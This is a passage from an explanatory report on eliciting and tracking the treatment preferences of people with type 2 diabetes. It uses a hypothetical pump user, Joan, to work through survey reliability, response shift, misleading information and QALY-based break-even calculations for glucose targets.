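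Patients' body weight may explain this better than their experience does, because heavier patients seemed more likely to be on a second drug. People with a body mass index of 30 or more gave a preference weight of 1.66 to losing 6 kg and 1.14 to losing 2 kg. Those below 25 valued the smaller loss more, with weights of 0.57 for losing 6 kg and 0.91 for losing 2 kg. Preferences also varied widely between individuals. The average preference weight for gaining 6 kg was −2.12, with a standard deviation of 1.95, so some people strongly disliked the idea and others barely minded.

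Nausea was the most important feature overall, but a designer could easily misread this result because the survey varied the risk of nausea from 0 to 50% and the risk of stroke only from 0 to 4%. Per percentage point, stroke weighed about three times as much as nausea. Respondents also preferred a weekly injection (0.35) to a daily tablet (−0.18), so a patient who complains about her injections may be objecting to how often she has them.

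### Before and after starting insulin

People who have never used insulin think worse of it than people who use it. Researchers measure this with the Insulin Treatment Appraisal Scale, on which patients agree or disagree with 20 statements, such as that taking insulin means they have failed to manage their diabetes with diet and tablets. *Further investigation of the psychometric properties of the insulin treatment appraisal scale* says total scores range from 20 to 100, with higher scores meaning more negative views. *Development and validation of the insulin treatment appraisal scale (ITAS)* reports an average of 60.9 for people who had never used insulin and 48.0 for those using it, excluding patients with very low well-being. Among patients with very low well-being, the averages were 65.5 and 52.9, so the gap was about 13 points in both groups.

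Unlike the surveys, Hermanns, Mahr and colleagues (2010), in *Barriers towards insulin therapy in type 2 diabetic patients*, questioned the same people twice, following 130 German patients for three months. At the start, 73 of them had never used insulin. Of those 73, 44 then began it because a specialist thought they should, and none refused.

| | Score at the start | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
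| Started insulin (44) | 49.2 | 46.2 |
| Stayed on tablets (29) | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| Already on insulin (57) | 45.8 | 44.5 |

At the end, the first two groups were 7.4 points apart (53.6 against 46.2). The people who started insulin had moved by 3.0 points, a real change but well under half of the gap. Another 2.0 points were there before anyone started, and the other 2.4 came from the tablet group becoming more negative, a change too small to be statistically reliable. Someone who surveyed only these two groups, and only at the end, might have attributed the whole gap to getting used to insulin.

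Patients' views did not all change in the same way. The individual changes had a standard deviation of 7.0, and if they followed a bell curve, about a third of the people who started insulin had the same or a worse opinion of it after three months. Some of that spread will be measurement error. Patients who started insulin also became less depressed, and their HbA1c fell from 9.1% to 7.1%, so part of the change in their views may reflect better mood or good results more than greater comfort with needles. Specialists chose who got insulin, the study was short, and Novo Nordisk helped to pay for it.

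Experience with a treatment can also make people less willing to choose it again. Among men with advanced prostate cancer, the share who would choose the same treatment again fell from 73.8% at the first follow-up to 65.6% at the last, according to *Satisfaction with treatment decision-making and long-term experiences of life-prolonging treatments*. Prostate cancer treatment is much harsher than insulin, but insulin can also cause bad experiences, such as Joan's two lows.

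### Coming to prefer what one was given

The best evidence that treatment itself shapes preferences concerns only the number of check-ups a year. Wermeling, Janssen and colleagues (2013), in *Satisfaction of well-controlled type 2 diabetes patients*, studied 2,215 Dutch patients who had good control without insulin. Those who strongly preferred check-ups every three or every six months got the schedule they wanted. The researchers randomly assigned the other 791, who had no strong preference, to one of the two schedules.

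After eighteen months, 57.8% of patients randomly assigned to three-monthly check-ups wanted frequent check-ups in future, compared with 34.4% of those assigned to six-monthly ones. Only 19.1% of patients still had no preference. Because assignment was random, prior differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between the groups. Some patients may have learned that their schedule suited them, and others may simply have become attached to it.

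Over a year and a half, patients who started with a strong preference mostly kept it. Of those who had asked for three-monthly check-ups, 86.6% still wanted frequent ones, and 76.6% of those who had asked for six-monthly check-ups still wanted them at least five months apart. Patients who started without a preference came to prefer whatever schedule the clinic gave them. It is reasonable to worry that the same happens with glucose targets, though this is a guess. If Joan never had a view about her target and the pump has aimed at 110 for three years, that setting may be part of why she is content with 110.

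### TriMaster: choosing after trying

TriMaster, a British trial, let patients try treatments before choosing between them, whereas most surveys ask people about treatments they have never had. *Patient preference for second and third line therapies in type 2 diabetes* (Shields, Angwin and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which recruited people aged 30 to 80 whose HbA1c was above 7.5% on metformin, with or without a sulfonylurea. Participants were to take three further drugs in random order, for sixteen weeks each: pioglitazone, which makes the body respond better to insulin; sitagliptin, a DPP-4 inhibitor; and canagliflozin, an SGLT-2 inhibitor. All three came in identical capsules, so neither patients nor staff knew which was which.

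Of the 525 people who entered, 458 tried all three drugs and 457 ranked them at the final visit. They ranked them twice, first based only on how they had felt, then again after hearing their HbA1c and weight on each drug.

| Preferred drug | Before seeing results | After seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone | 108 (23.6%) | 115 (25.2%) |
| Sitagliptin | 152 (33.3%) | 158 (34.6%) |
| Canagliflozin | 170 (37.2%) | 175 (38.3%) |
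| No preference | 27 (5.9%) | 9 (2.0%) |

Between the two rankings, 125 people (27%) changed their answer, but the totals hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Tracking only the averages would have made preferences look stable. Of the 125, 105 gave their HbA1c, their weight or both as the reason.

The three drugs lowered glucose about equally well on average, but their effects differed within individual patients, and patients were good at finding the one that suited them. Before seeing any results, 53% preferred the drug that had given them their lowest HbA1c, and afterwards 70% did. In the final ranking, 67% chose the drug that had given them the fewest side effects. If every patient had received canagliflozin, the overall favourite, only 30% would have been on the drug that gave them their lowest HbA1c and 50% on the one that gave them the fewest side effects.

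Before the trial, 86% of participants called weight important or very important, yet only 45% chose the drug on which they weighed least. That drug was canagliflozin for 77% of participants, so it would have been the clear favourite if most people had put weight first. Shields and colleagues point out that the differences were modest, from an average gain of 1.9 kg on pioglitazone to a loss of 2 kg on canagliflozin. A patient can sincerely say that weight matters and still be unwilling to give up much for two kilograms. A designer who asks patients to rate the importance of each factor separately will get many answers like that.

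In the earlier formula, TriMaster mostly changed patients' estimates of P. They learned how their own bodies responded to each drug, and those who switched after seeing their HbA1c were correcting a belief. The trial is therefore strong evidence that experience forms a preference between treatments, but weak evidence that it changes what people value. Participants took each drug for only four months, too short to reveal rare harms or late complications, and 95% of them were White. Nobody asked them a year later whether they would still choose the same drug.

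### Frail patients over six months

Late in life, preferences may change because health changes. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) followed frail people in south London who had recently been acutely ill and whose median age was 84. The study was not specific to diabetes. At the start, 82 people rated the importance of six aims from 0 to 4, then named the most important. The researchers repeated the questions after 12 and 24 weeks. Twelve people died during the study, and 64 completed it.

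A rating counted as stable if it changed by no more than one point. Ratings of the importance of being comfortable were stable in 86% of people, and ratings of the importance of extending life were stable in 61%. Ratings of the other four aims (quality of life, independence, supporting the people close to them and staying out of hospital) were stable in 80–86%. Extending life was also the aim that the fewest people thought important (32–43% of people, depending on the interview).

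Fourteen people came to care more about extending life at some point and thirteen came to care less, including some who did both. A rule that lowered the priority of survival as patients grew frailer would have been wrong about half the time.

The single most important aim was far less stable, changing at least once in 82% of people. Most of them rated five of the six aims as important, so they were choosing between near equals, and a small shift was enough to put a different one first. Still, a system built around one "top priority" would need to adjust as that priority changed.

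Etkind and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the participants repeatedly. Preferences tended to stay the same when they fitted a person's deeper values, when the person had family support, or when care had been memorably good or bad. One woman in her late eighties had disliked hospital so much that she consistently wanted to stay out of it. Changes usually followed a new awareness of the person's own health, and sometimes an event in their life. People were poor judges of whether their preferences would change. Some who expected no change gave different answers in the questionnaires, while others who expected to change did not.

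### The missing decades

These diabetes studies followed preferences for at most eighteen months, while Joan's treatment lasts thirty years. Larger and longer studies of people with diabetes exist, but they tend to measure things other than preferences. *Trajectories of quality of life in people with diabetes mellitus* (Mendorf, Heimrich et al., 2024) tracked 2,989 Europeans with diabetes from 2013 to 2017 and found that their quality of life was stable on average. What people want can change even when their quality of life doesn't, so this finding doesn't show whether their preferences shifted.

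A method for tracking preferences over time already exists. In *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) asked 909 trial participants how much they valued preventive dental care, at the start and then every year for three years, and tested whether the treatment participants had received affected their answers. A similar study could ask people with diabetes about glucose targets and injections, ideally for much longer. Interviews with people who have had diabetes for thirty or forty years would help explain the changes, though they would rely on people accurately remembering what they wanted at 45.

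### What a designer may assume, and what to ask

A few patterns are reliable enough to use as a first guess about a patient who has not yet answered questions about her preferences. Patients who have never injected will probably think somewhat better of insulin after a few months on it, and those who have had a bad side effect will probably be warier of the next drug that can cause it. Heavier patients will usually want to lose more weight than lighter ones. A patient who has tried two drugs knows something about them that we could not learn by surveying other patients, and she will make a better-informed choice if she sees her own results first.

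Age and years since diagnosis do not belong on that list. They may justify a different target on medical grounds, but there is little evidence that they change what a patient values, and some of it points in the opposite direction. A designer who wants a looser target for everyone over 75 should describe it as a medical rule.

Even the well-supported patterns are averages, so they should not change any patient's settings by themselves. Suppose a program gave less weight to the nuisance of injections after a patient's first three months on insulin, because patients get used to them. Based on the figures from Hermanns and colleagues, this change would be in the right direction for roughly two thirds of the people who started insulin. For the rest, the program would discount their complaints about injections when they had the most reason to complain.

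So the system has to ask each patient about the trade-offs that its settings control. For Joan, these include how many more lows she would accept for a lower HbA1c, and whether the needle, the frequency or the arithmetic wears her out. Importance ratings are a poor substitute, as the answers about weight in TriMaster showed. In the Dutch blood-pressure survey, 94% of patients said they preferred to leave decisions about their drugs to their doctor, which means many people will not give a view unless asked.

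The record should include each answer and its circumstances: the patient's treatment and mood at the time, the treatments she had already tried, and any recent severe low or hospital stay. Joan's request for 8% means something different if she made it in the week after a frightening night than if she has made it at every visit for a year.

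## Telling a changed preference from noise or a changed belief

At 59, Joan tells her clinic that an HbA1c of 7% is worth the trouble of her insulin. At 60, she says she would rather aim for 8%. She may have changed her mind, but a new belief or a bad month could also explain her answer, and people give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. The clinic should take her answer seriously without changing the pump's settings because of it alone. It should repeat last year's question in the same words a week or two later, find out what she now believes about her risks and how she has been feeling, and ask why she wants the change. How strong the repeated answer is as evidence depends on how reliable the question is.

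### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the patient directly. In *Validation of the Global Treatment Burden Question (GTBQ)*, Gamlin, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked British adults with several long-term conditions how hard they had found the work of looking after their health, offering five answers from "not hard" to "extremely hard". *Understanding Medicine Preferences of Older Adults* asked people whether they would prefer to start a diabetes medicine, and later whether they would prefer to stop it. Such questions take seconds to answer, but answering them doesn't require the patient to give anything up.

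Discrete choice experiments, like the ones in Nanjing and Germany, force a trade-off because every option has some drawback. But *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, from the health economics society ISPOR, points out that researchers designed many such methods to find the average preferences of a group. One patient's ten or fifteen choices give a much rougher estimate of how much each feature of a treatment matters to her.

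A time trade-off produces a value on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The interviewer asks Joan to imagine 20 more years on her present treatment, then offers her fewer years in full health. If 18 healthy years seem just as good to her, the value of life on her treatment is 18/20 = 0.90, a disutility of 0.10. Ridderstråle, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the impact of changes in HbA1c, body weight and insulin injection*, used this method with 4,060 people in three countries. They measured each person's value only to the nearest 0.05, or one year in twenty. One percentage point of HbA1c changed the value by 0.025–0.034 on average, which is too small a difference for a single patient's answer to show.

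The standard gamble uses risk instead of years. Joan chooses between staying on her treatment for certain and a gamble that gives her full health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. If she finds the two options equally good when *p* is 0.95, the value of staying on her treatment is 0.95. People who hate taking risks give high values whatever they think of the treatment.

### How often people repeat their answers

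Researchers measure test-retest reliability by asking the same people the same questions twice, close enough together that their views have probably not changed. For choices, they count identical answers. Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, found that 76.4% of choices were identical after two weeks. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so they also calculated kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible: (0.764 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.528.

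The usual measure of agreement for scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people or between the things they are rating. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement.

Several other teams have run such tests. Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2018) worked in Indonesia (*Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*), and Gamper, Holzner and colleagues worked in Germany and France (*Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*). *Test - re-test reliability of health state valuation techniques* describes a postal survey of the general population. The standard gamble figure comes from *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, a Lebanese study that reinterviewed only 21 people.

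| Method | Study | Agreement between the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Gamlin and colleagues | ICC 0.66 among 97 people, most of them retested within a few weeks |
| Discrete choice | Xie and colleagues | 76.4% of choices identical after two weeks |
| Discrete choice | Purba and colleagues | 72.5% identical after two weeks |
| Discrete choice | Gamper and colleagues | 80.2% (Germany) and 70.6% (France) identical after four to six weeks |
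| Time trade-off | Xie and colleagues | ICC 0.958, with 59.3% of values identical, after two weeks |
| Time trade-off | Postal survey | ICC from 0.40 to 0.88 |
| Standard gamble | Lebanese study | ICC 0.667 after three to four weeks |

Someone who answers ten choice questions twice in a fortnight will typically change two or three answers, so one reversed choice is very weak evidence of a changed preference. The time trade-off answers look far more consistent, with an ICC of 0.958, but two in five values still changed. An ICC also tends to be high when people rate very different states of health, and Joan's treatment options differ much less. Apart from Gamlin's patients, most of these people were members of the public judging imaginary states of health, so the figures are only a rough guide to how patients judge their own treatment.

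As with the drug rankings in TriMaster, group averages are much more stable than individual preferences. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* examined 36 weights estimated separately for each person. Agreement between test and retest was poor for 23 of the weights and moderate for 12, yet the group averages changed by only 0.004. Patients were less consistent than the general public. When a published survey reports stable preferences, a designer should therefore check whether the group average or each person's preferences were stable.

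### How far a burden score must move

The Treatment Burden Questionnaire has 15 questions about things like taking medicine, checking one's own readings, diet and cost. Patients score each from 0 to 10, so the total runs from 0 to 150. In *Adaptation and validation of the Treatment Burden Questionnaire (TBQ) in English* (Tran, Harrington and colleagues, 2014), 282 people filled it in twice, two weeks apart. The ICC was a respectable 0.77, and the average score changed by less than a point. But the 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain 95% of the differences between each person's two scores, ran from −43.5 to 42.3.

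Those limits are enough to calculate the smallest change that exceeds the questionnaire's error. They extend 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average difference, so the standard deviation of the differences is

SD = (42.3 + 43.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 85.8 / 3.92 = 21.9

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the error in a single score. A difference contains the error of two scores, which is why √2 appears in both steps of the formula in *Post-intensive care screening*, a validation of another questionnaire:

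SEM = SD / √2 = 21.9 / 1.414 = 15.5

Smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM = 1.96 × 1.414 × 15.5 ≈ 43

Joan's score would therefore have to move by about 43 points, more than a quarter of the scale. A rise from 45 at age 57 to 75 at age 60 would fall short. It would still be weak evidence that her burden had changed, and worth following up, because a difference of 30 points or more in either direction would occur about 17% of the time with no real change.

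Repeating the questionnaire makes smaller changes detectable. If Joan fills it in three times in each period and the clinic averages the scores, the threshold falls to 43/√3, or about 25, so a rise of 30 now exceeds it. This assumes that the errors are independent and that her burden is steady within each period. Averaging over patients has the same effect. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* divides the individual threshold by √n to get the threshold for a group, which is about 4 points for 100 patients. So a clinic could detect that its pump users as a group are finding treatment harder well before it could be sure that Joan is.

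These thresholds are approximate for diabetes, because only 19 of the 282 people had it, and Tran and colleagues warn that reliability may differ in other populations. Some of the two-week "error" is probably real change, since people have bad weeks. The score measures how heavy treatment feels, not what the patient would give up to lighten it, so even a 50-point rise is only a reason to ask Joan what she wants. Her doctor's impression is a poor substitute for asking. When researchers tested the original French questionnaire in *Development and description of measurement properties of an instrument*, doctors' estimates of their patients' burden agreed only weakly with the patients' own (ICC 0.38).

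### Careless answers and changed questions

A survey can check for random answers by repeating one question in the same sitting and including another in which one option is plainly worse. Of the patients in *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, 86.4% answered the repeated question the same way and 94.8% avoided the worse option. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, only 57.9% of repeated choices matched.

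A failed check may also mean that the patient misunderstood. In *Guidance or Misdirection?*, Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026) offered 626 people with heart failure a choice between no device and two devices that carried risks but no benefit. More than half (340) picked a device. Some may have assumed that nobody would offer them a useless one. According to ISPOR, inconsistent answers can indicate that a patient needs more information, guidance or time, so a clinic should explain the question again before it discards the answer.

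The order of the questions can also affect the answers. For *How information about the time requirements and legacy effects of treatments* (2016), Laiteerapong, Fairchild and colleagues interviewed 60 people with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure about adding a drug for each condition, and randomly chose which condition came first. Of the 29 who heard about blood pressure first, 27 said they were likely to start a drug, compared with 21 of the 31 who heard about diabetes first. A system should therefore store the exact wording and order of its questions, and whether an app or a doctor asked them. If a question has to change, the clinic can ask the old and new versions at the same visit to see how much the wording affects the answer.

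### A choice that changed with information

Laiteerapong and colleagues interviewed patients mainly to find out how they react to learning when a treatment's benefits arrive. The participants were between 40 and 70, had had diabetes for less than ten years and took tablets for it. The interviewer described an extra once-daily tablet that was affordable, had few side effects and moderately lowered the risk of complications. On a scale from 1 to 10, 72% rated their likelihood of starting it at 7 or more.

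The interviewer then told patients that the long-term benefits would take ten years to arrive and asked whether this changed their answer. Next, the patients learned that they could stop the tablet after those ten years and keep the benefits for another ten.

| Likelihood of starting the diabetes tablet | After hearing of the ten-year wait | After hearing that benefits would last |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1 (2%) | 19 (32%) |
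| Unchanged | 35 (58%) | 40 (67%) |
| Lower | 24 (40%) | 1 (2%) |

The 24 people had learned that the protection would come later than they thought. They are unlikely to have come to care less about blindness or amputation during one interview. In terms of the earlier formula, their beliefs about the outcomes changed while the value they placed on each outcome stayed the same. When the same interviewer described a blood-pressure tablet with a three-year wait, only 8 people became less likely to start it.

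Laiteerapong and colleagues interpret the result partly in terms of time preference, how strongly a person favours benefits now over benefits later. They suggest that information about lasting benefits may even lead some patients to give later benefits more weight. But a patient may have been impatient all along and changed her answer that day because the information gave her a reason to act on her impatience. Her impatience would then explain why the information put her off when it left most of the others unmoved.

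The study had no group that answered the question again without new information, so some of the changes may be noise. A randomised survey, *Length of time periods in treatment effect descriptions*, provides firmer evidence that information alters choices. Among people who read that a preventive drug would delay the event by one month, 45.5% were willing to start it, compared with 80.5% of those who read that the delay would be eighteen months.

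To check for a changed belief, the clinic should ask the patient what she expects to happen with and without the treatment, correct any mistakes, and repeat the question once she has had time to think. If Joan then wants 7% again, her belief had changed. If she still wants 8%, her values have probably changed. Telling her the facts isn't enough, because she may not believe them. Some of the Chicago patients doubted that a drug could keep working after it left the body.

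The clinic's own information also needs checking. The ten-year figure comes from the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which took that long to demonstrate fewer small-vessel complications. An individual patient may start to benefit sooner, so "ten years to get the benefits" could give patients a false belief. In UChicago Medicine's *Delayed benefits of diabetes, blood pressure medications can discourage patients*, Laiteerapong described the discomfort of knowing that even an honest account could put patients off the drugs they need. A clinic that corrects beliefs only when patients ask for less treatment is steering them, so it should ask the same questions when patients want more.

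### Distress and response shift

Low mood can make treatment feel more burdensome, and burdensome treatment can lower a patient's mood. Tran and colleagues found a correlation of −0.50 between burden and mental quality of life, but this doesn't show which causes the other. The clinic can check for low mood when it records the preference, using a standard depression questionnaire and a short diabetes distress scale, such as the five-question one that Ridderstråle and colleagues used. If Joan became depressed around the time of her request, and the decision can safely wait, the clinic should treat the depression and ask her again.

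Distress about the diabetes itself needs more care. If Joan's distress comes from the pump's alarms and the fear of another low, those are part of her treatment burden and a sound reason to want less of it. Waiting for the distress to pass would amount to telling her to get used to what she is complaining about.

The meaning of a patient's ratings can also change. In 1999 the quality-of-life researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out a model of this, which they called response shift. It has three forms. In recalibration, the patient's standard changes. After a week in hospital, Joan might score her alarms at 4 instead of 8, though they wake her just as often. In reprioritisation, she values sleep more than before. In reconceptualisation, she comes to mean something different by "burden", perhaps including the worry she causes her son.

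One check for recalibration is the then-test, in which the patient rates last year again from today's standpoint. Suppose Joan scored her burden at 70 last year and now rates that same year at 50. Her standard may have moved by 20 points, so the clinic should compare today's score with 50. But she may also misremember last year. Counts, such as the number of nights an alarm woke her, are less affected by shifting standards or faulty memory.

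Later work has not produced a standard correction. A meta-analysis that Schwartz led in 2006 found mostly small effects, in both directions. In 2010 Peter Ubel and two colleagues argued for dropping the term "response shift" because it combines measurement error with real changes in people's lives. Their objection applies to the clinic because recalibration is a reason to discount a changed score, but reprioritisation is a change in values, which the clinic is trying to detect.

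### Kidney choices that changed within days

Software that learns preferences from people's choices has to deal with all these explanations at once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the choices are unstable. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a single available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. A session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

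On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the two patients were closely matched by the respondent's own standards, and when they weighed many features at once. The researchers fitted a simple model to each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the link was weak (correlation of −0.12).

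Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict each person's choices. With models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent priorities than for people who were stable in both. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for all groups. Random answers also raise the error rate, so these gaps alone don't show that the models missed a real change. The results over time are stronger evidence, because in three of four tests, models trained on one session became less accurate for the unstable group as people answered more questions.

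Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate when a person's judgement has developed through experience and reflection, or the person has adopted new values. A system should follow such changes and ignore those that come from tiredness, inattention or bias. The researchers admit that choices alone often don't show which kind of change has occurred. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Of the usual technical remedies, giving recent answers more weight suits real change, while training methods that tolerate errors suit noise, so a designer has to find out why answers are changing before choosing either. The researchers conclude that systems need people's reasons as well as their choices.

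The study lasted days, and its participants judged strangers. Joan has lived with her own treatment for years, so her answers may be steadier. But the finding about close comparisons probably applies to her too. If she wavers between 7% and 8%, she may consider them about equally good.

### Missed changes and false alarms

If a clinic mistakes a real change in preference for noise, it overrides the patient, and the software keeps adjusting her treatment toward a goal she has given up. If the clinic mistakes noise for a real change, her target and doses shift back and forth, and she may never stay on one plan long enough to judge it.

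Lowering the threshold for a change in the burden questionnaire score misses fewer real changes but causes more false alarms. If Joan's burden has really risen by 30 points, a clinic using a threshold of 43 would miss the rise about 72% of the time. A threshold of 28 would reduce this to about 46%, but it would raise false alarms from 5% to 20% of comparisons among patients whose burden has not changed. For a patient whose burden stays the same, yearly comparisons from age 57 to 75 would produce three or four false alarms instead of about one.

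Three or four false alarms in eighteen years are acceptable if each leads only to a conversation, but far too many if each automatically loosens the glucose target. The same score may therefore be enough to justify asking Joan a question but not enough to justify any change to her pump.

The 43-point threshold describes the error in a questionnaire and doesn't apply to a request Joan makes in her own words. A clinic that used it to turn down a clear request would be misusing the statistics. If she asks for 8% again two weeks later, understands what it may do to her eyes and kidneys, is not depressed, and gives the same reasons as before, the clinic has no good grounds for calling her request noise.

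## Calculating whether the change would alter the treatment

Suppose the clinic has repeated its question, checked Joan's beliefs and mood, and concluded that she really finds her treatment harder than she used to. It may still not have to decide whether her past, present or projected preferences should count. If they all lead to the same treatment, the clinic can prescribe it. The choice matters only when they lead to different treatments, and the clinic can calculate whether they do.

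In principle, the clinic works out what each available treatment is worth to Joan using her past values, then her present ones, then the ones it expects her to hold later. If the same treatment comes out best each time, it can stop there. For a single decision, such as whether to keep up a treatment that lowers HbA1c by one point, the sum is short:

net gain = health gain − (burden × years of treatment)

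The burden is a disutility, so a burden of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 3.7 days of full health a year. Dividing the health gain by the years of treatment gives the break-even burden, at which the treatment does as much harm as good. Two views of the burden lead to different treatment decisions only if the break-even burden lies between them. If both are below it, the patient should have the treatment on either view, and if both are above it, she should not.

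### The simulation

The health gain is the hardest part to calculate because no trial has followed patients for long enough to measure it. Vijan, Sussman and colleagues estimated it with a Markov model in *The effect of patients' risks and preferences on health gains with glucose lowering* (2014). A program moves simulated patients between states of health, such as early kidney damage and kidney failure, with a set probability for each move. It weights the time in each state by quality of life, subtracts the burden of treatment, and adds up the results until death. Running the model with and without the treatment gives the difference in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

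The researchers took the effects on eyes, kidneys and nerves from the UK Prospective Diabetes Study. The main inputs were:

| Part of the body | Assumed effect of lower HbA1c | Quality of life after serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 29% less laser treatment of the retina, per 0.9 points | 0.69 with visual loss |
| Kidneys | 33% less early protein leakage, per 0.9 points | 0.61 with kidney failure |
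| Nerves | 19% less nerve damage, per 0.9 points | 0.60 after an amputation |
| Heart | 15% fewer coronary events, per 1 point | 0.88 after a heart attack |

Across runs of the model, the burden ranged from 0.001, a figure that earlier studies had used for taking a daily pill, to 0.05. Published estimates for insulin ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. The model's life expectancies agreed well with separate projections from the UK study.

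Vijan and colleagues report the results as QALYs gained per 100 years of treatment. These are their figures for lowering HbA1c from 8.5% to 7.5%:

| Burden | Diagnosed at 45 | Diagnosed at 55 | Diagnosed at 65 | Diagnosed at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.47 | 2.65 | 1.78 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.36 | 1.56 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 0.025 | 0.52 | −0.26 | −1.05 | −1.69 |
| 0.05 | −2.50 | −3.24 | −3.96 | −4.50 |

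Raising the burden from 0.01 to 0.025 means losing another five and a half days of full health a year. At ages 55 and 65, this is enough to turn a worthwhile treatment into a harmful one.

### Joan's three views of the burden

Suppose Joan's past burden was 0.01, her present burden is 0.025, and the clinic expects it to return to 0.01 once she gets used to the pump. Whether burdens fall like this varies from patient to patient. Because her past and projected burdens are equal, the clinic only has to decide how much weight, *w*, to give her present view. How it divides the remaining weight between the other two views doesn't affect the result.

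At 65, the treatment gains 0.72 on the past and projected views and loses 1.05 on the present one. The weighted result is

(1 − w) × 0.72 + w × (−1.05) = 0.72 − 1.77w

This reaches zero when w = 0.72 / 1.77 = 0.41. If the present view has a weight above 41%, the recommendation changes from treating to not treating. The same steps give the threshold for the other ages.

| Age at diagnosis | Calculation | Weight on the present view that reverses the recommendation | Break-even burden |
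|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.36 / (2.36 − 0.52) = 1.28 | Never reached | 0.029 (10.7 days a year) |
| 55 | 1.56 / (1.56 + 0.26) = 0.86 | 86% | 0.023 (8.3 days) |
| 65 | 0.72 / (0.72 + 1.05) = 0.41 | 41% | 0.016 (5.9 days) |
| 75 | 0.01 / (0.01 + 1.69) = 0.006 | Under 1% | 0.010 (3.7 days) |

At 45, the present view would need a weight above 100% to change the recommendation, so even a clinic that used only that view would recommend treatment. At 75, the past and projected views favour treatment by 0.01 QALYs per 100 years, or less than four days of full health in a century. This is effectively a tie, so almost any weight on the present view decides the recommendation. The clinic's choice of weight matters most between these ages.

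Linear interpolation is safe here because the results fall almost linearly as the burden rises, by about 0.12 QALYs for each extra 0.001. The figures are per 100 years of treatment, but the number of years cancels out in the division.

Lowering HbA1c from 7.5% to 6.5% has a smaller benefit, so the present view needs less weight to reverse the recommendation. The weight needed is 97% at age 45, 59% at 55 and 21% at 65. At 75, the treatment does harm even at a burden of 0.01, so the recommendation under all three views is to leave it out.

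Joan's choice between 7% and 8% falls halfway between the two sets of figures, and her age, 60, is halfway between 55 and 65. Averaging the four relevant results gives a gain of 0.93 at her past burden and a loss of 0.85 at her present one. The recommendation reverses when her present view has a weight of 0.93 / 1.78, or about 52%, so a clinic that gave it the same weight as the other two views combined would find almost no difference between the targets.

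The result also depends on how much Joan is forecast to get used to the pump. If she gets only partly used to it and her burden settles at 0.018, her projected view would still favour treatment at 55, where the break-even burden is 0.023. At 65, the break-even burden is 0.016, so her projected view would be against treatment, as her present view is.

All these break-even burdens are below 0.03, so a time trade-off that works in steps of 0.05 can't show whether Joan's burden is above or below break-even. The clinic could instead ask her directly whether she would give up six days of good health a year, the break-even figure, to be rid of the extra treatment.

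### Starting insulin ten years into the disease

The ages in the table are ages at diagnosis. Joan was diagnosed at 45, so the figures for 65 describe a woman who has just developed diabetes, not Joan after twenty years of it. Joan may already have damage without symptoms, which raises her risk, but treatment that begins late has less time to prevent complications.

Vijan and colleagues also modelled a case closer to hers, in which a patient diagnosed at 45 adds insulin ten years later and lowers HbA1c by one point. They put the burden at 0.0372, made up of 0.03 for daily injections, 0.007 for weight gain and a tiny amount for hypoglycaemia. The patient lost 0.495 QALYs over her lifetime.

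Using Joan's own burdens would change that result, according to a rough calculation. If she has 20 to 25 years of insulin ahead of her, a burden of 0.01 instead of 0.0372 adds 0.54–0.68 QALYs, for a net gain of about 0.05–0.19. A burden of 0.025 adds only 0.24–0.31, which leaves a net loss of about 0.19–0.25. Her views still conflict, but her present view needs a weight of only 16–49% to prevail, compared with 86% for someone newly diagnosed at 55.

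Most of the burden in this case comes from the injections. But NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2026), an economic report from the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, assigns injections no disutility because, in the committee's experience, it "tended to dissipate over time". In the terms used here, the committee applied a projected preference to everybody. Removing the 0.03 disutility for injections from Vijan and colleagues' insulin case would add 0.60–0.75 QALYs and turn the loss into a gain of 0.1–0.26. The committee's published discussion does stress telling patients about the burden so that they can make their own choice, but a designer who copied the model into a dosing program would copy its assumption about injections and not this advice.

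An average burden can mislead in the same way, because it may not match any typical patient's burden. Vijan and colleagues assume that one in ten patients on metformin has lasting stomach trouble, with a burden of 0.04, and that the rest have almost no burden. They therefore give metformin an average burden of 0.004.

### The assumption about the heart

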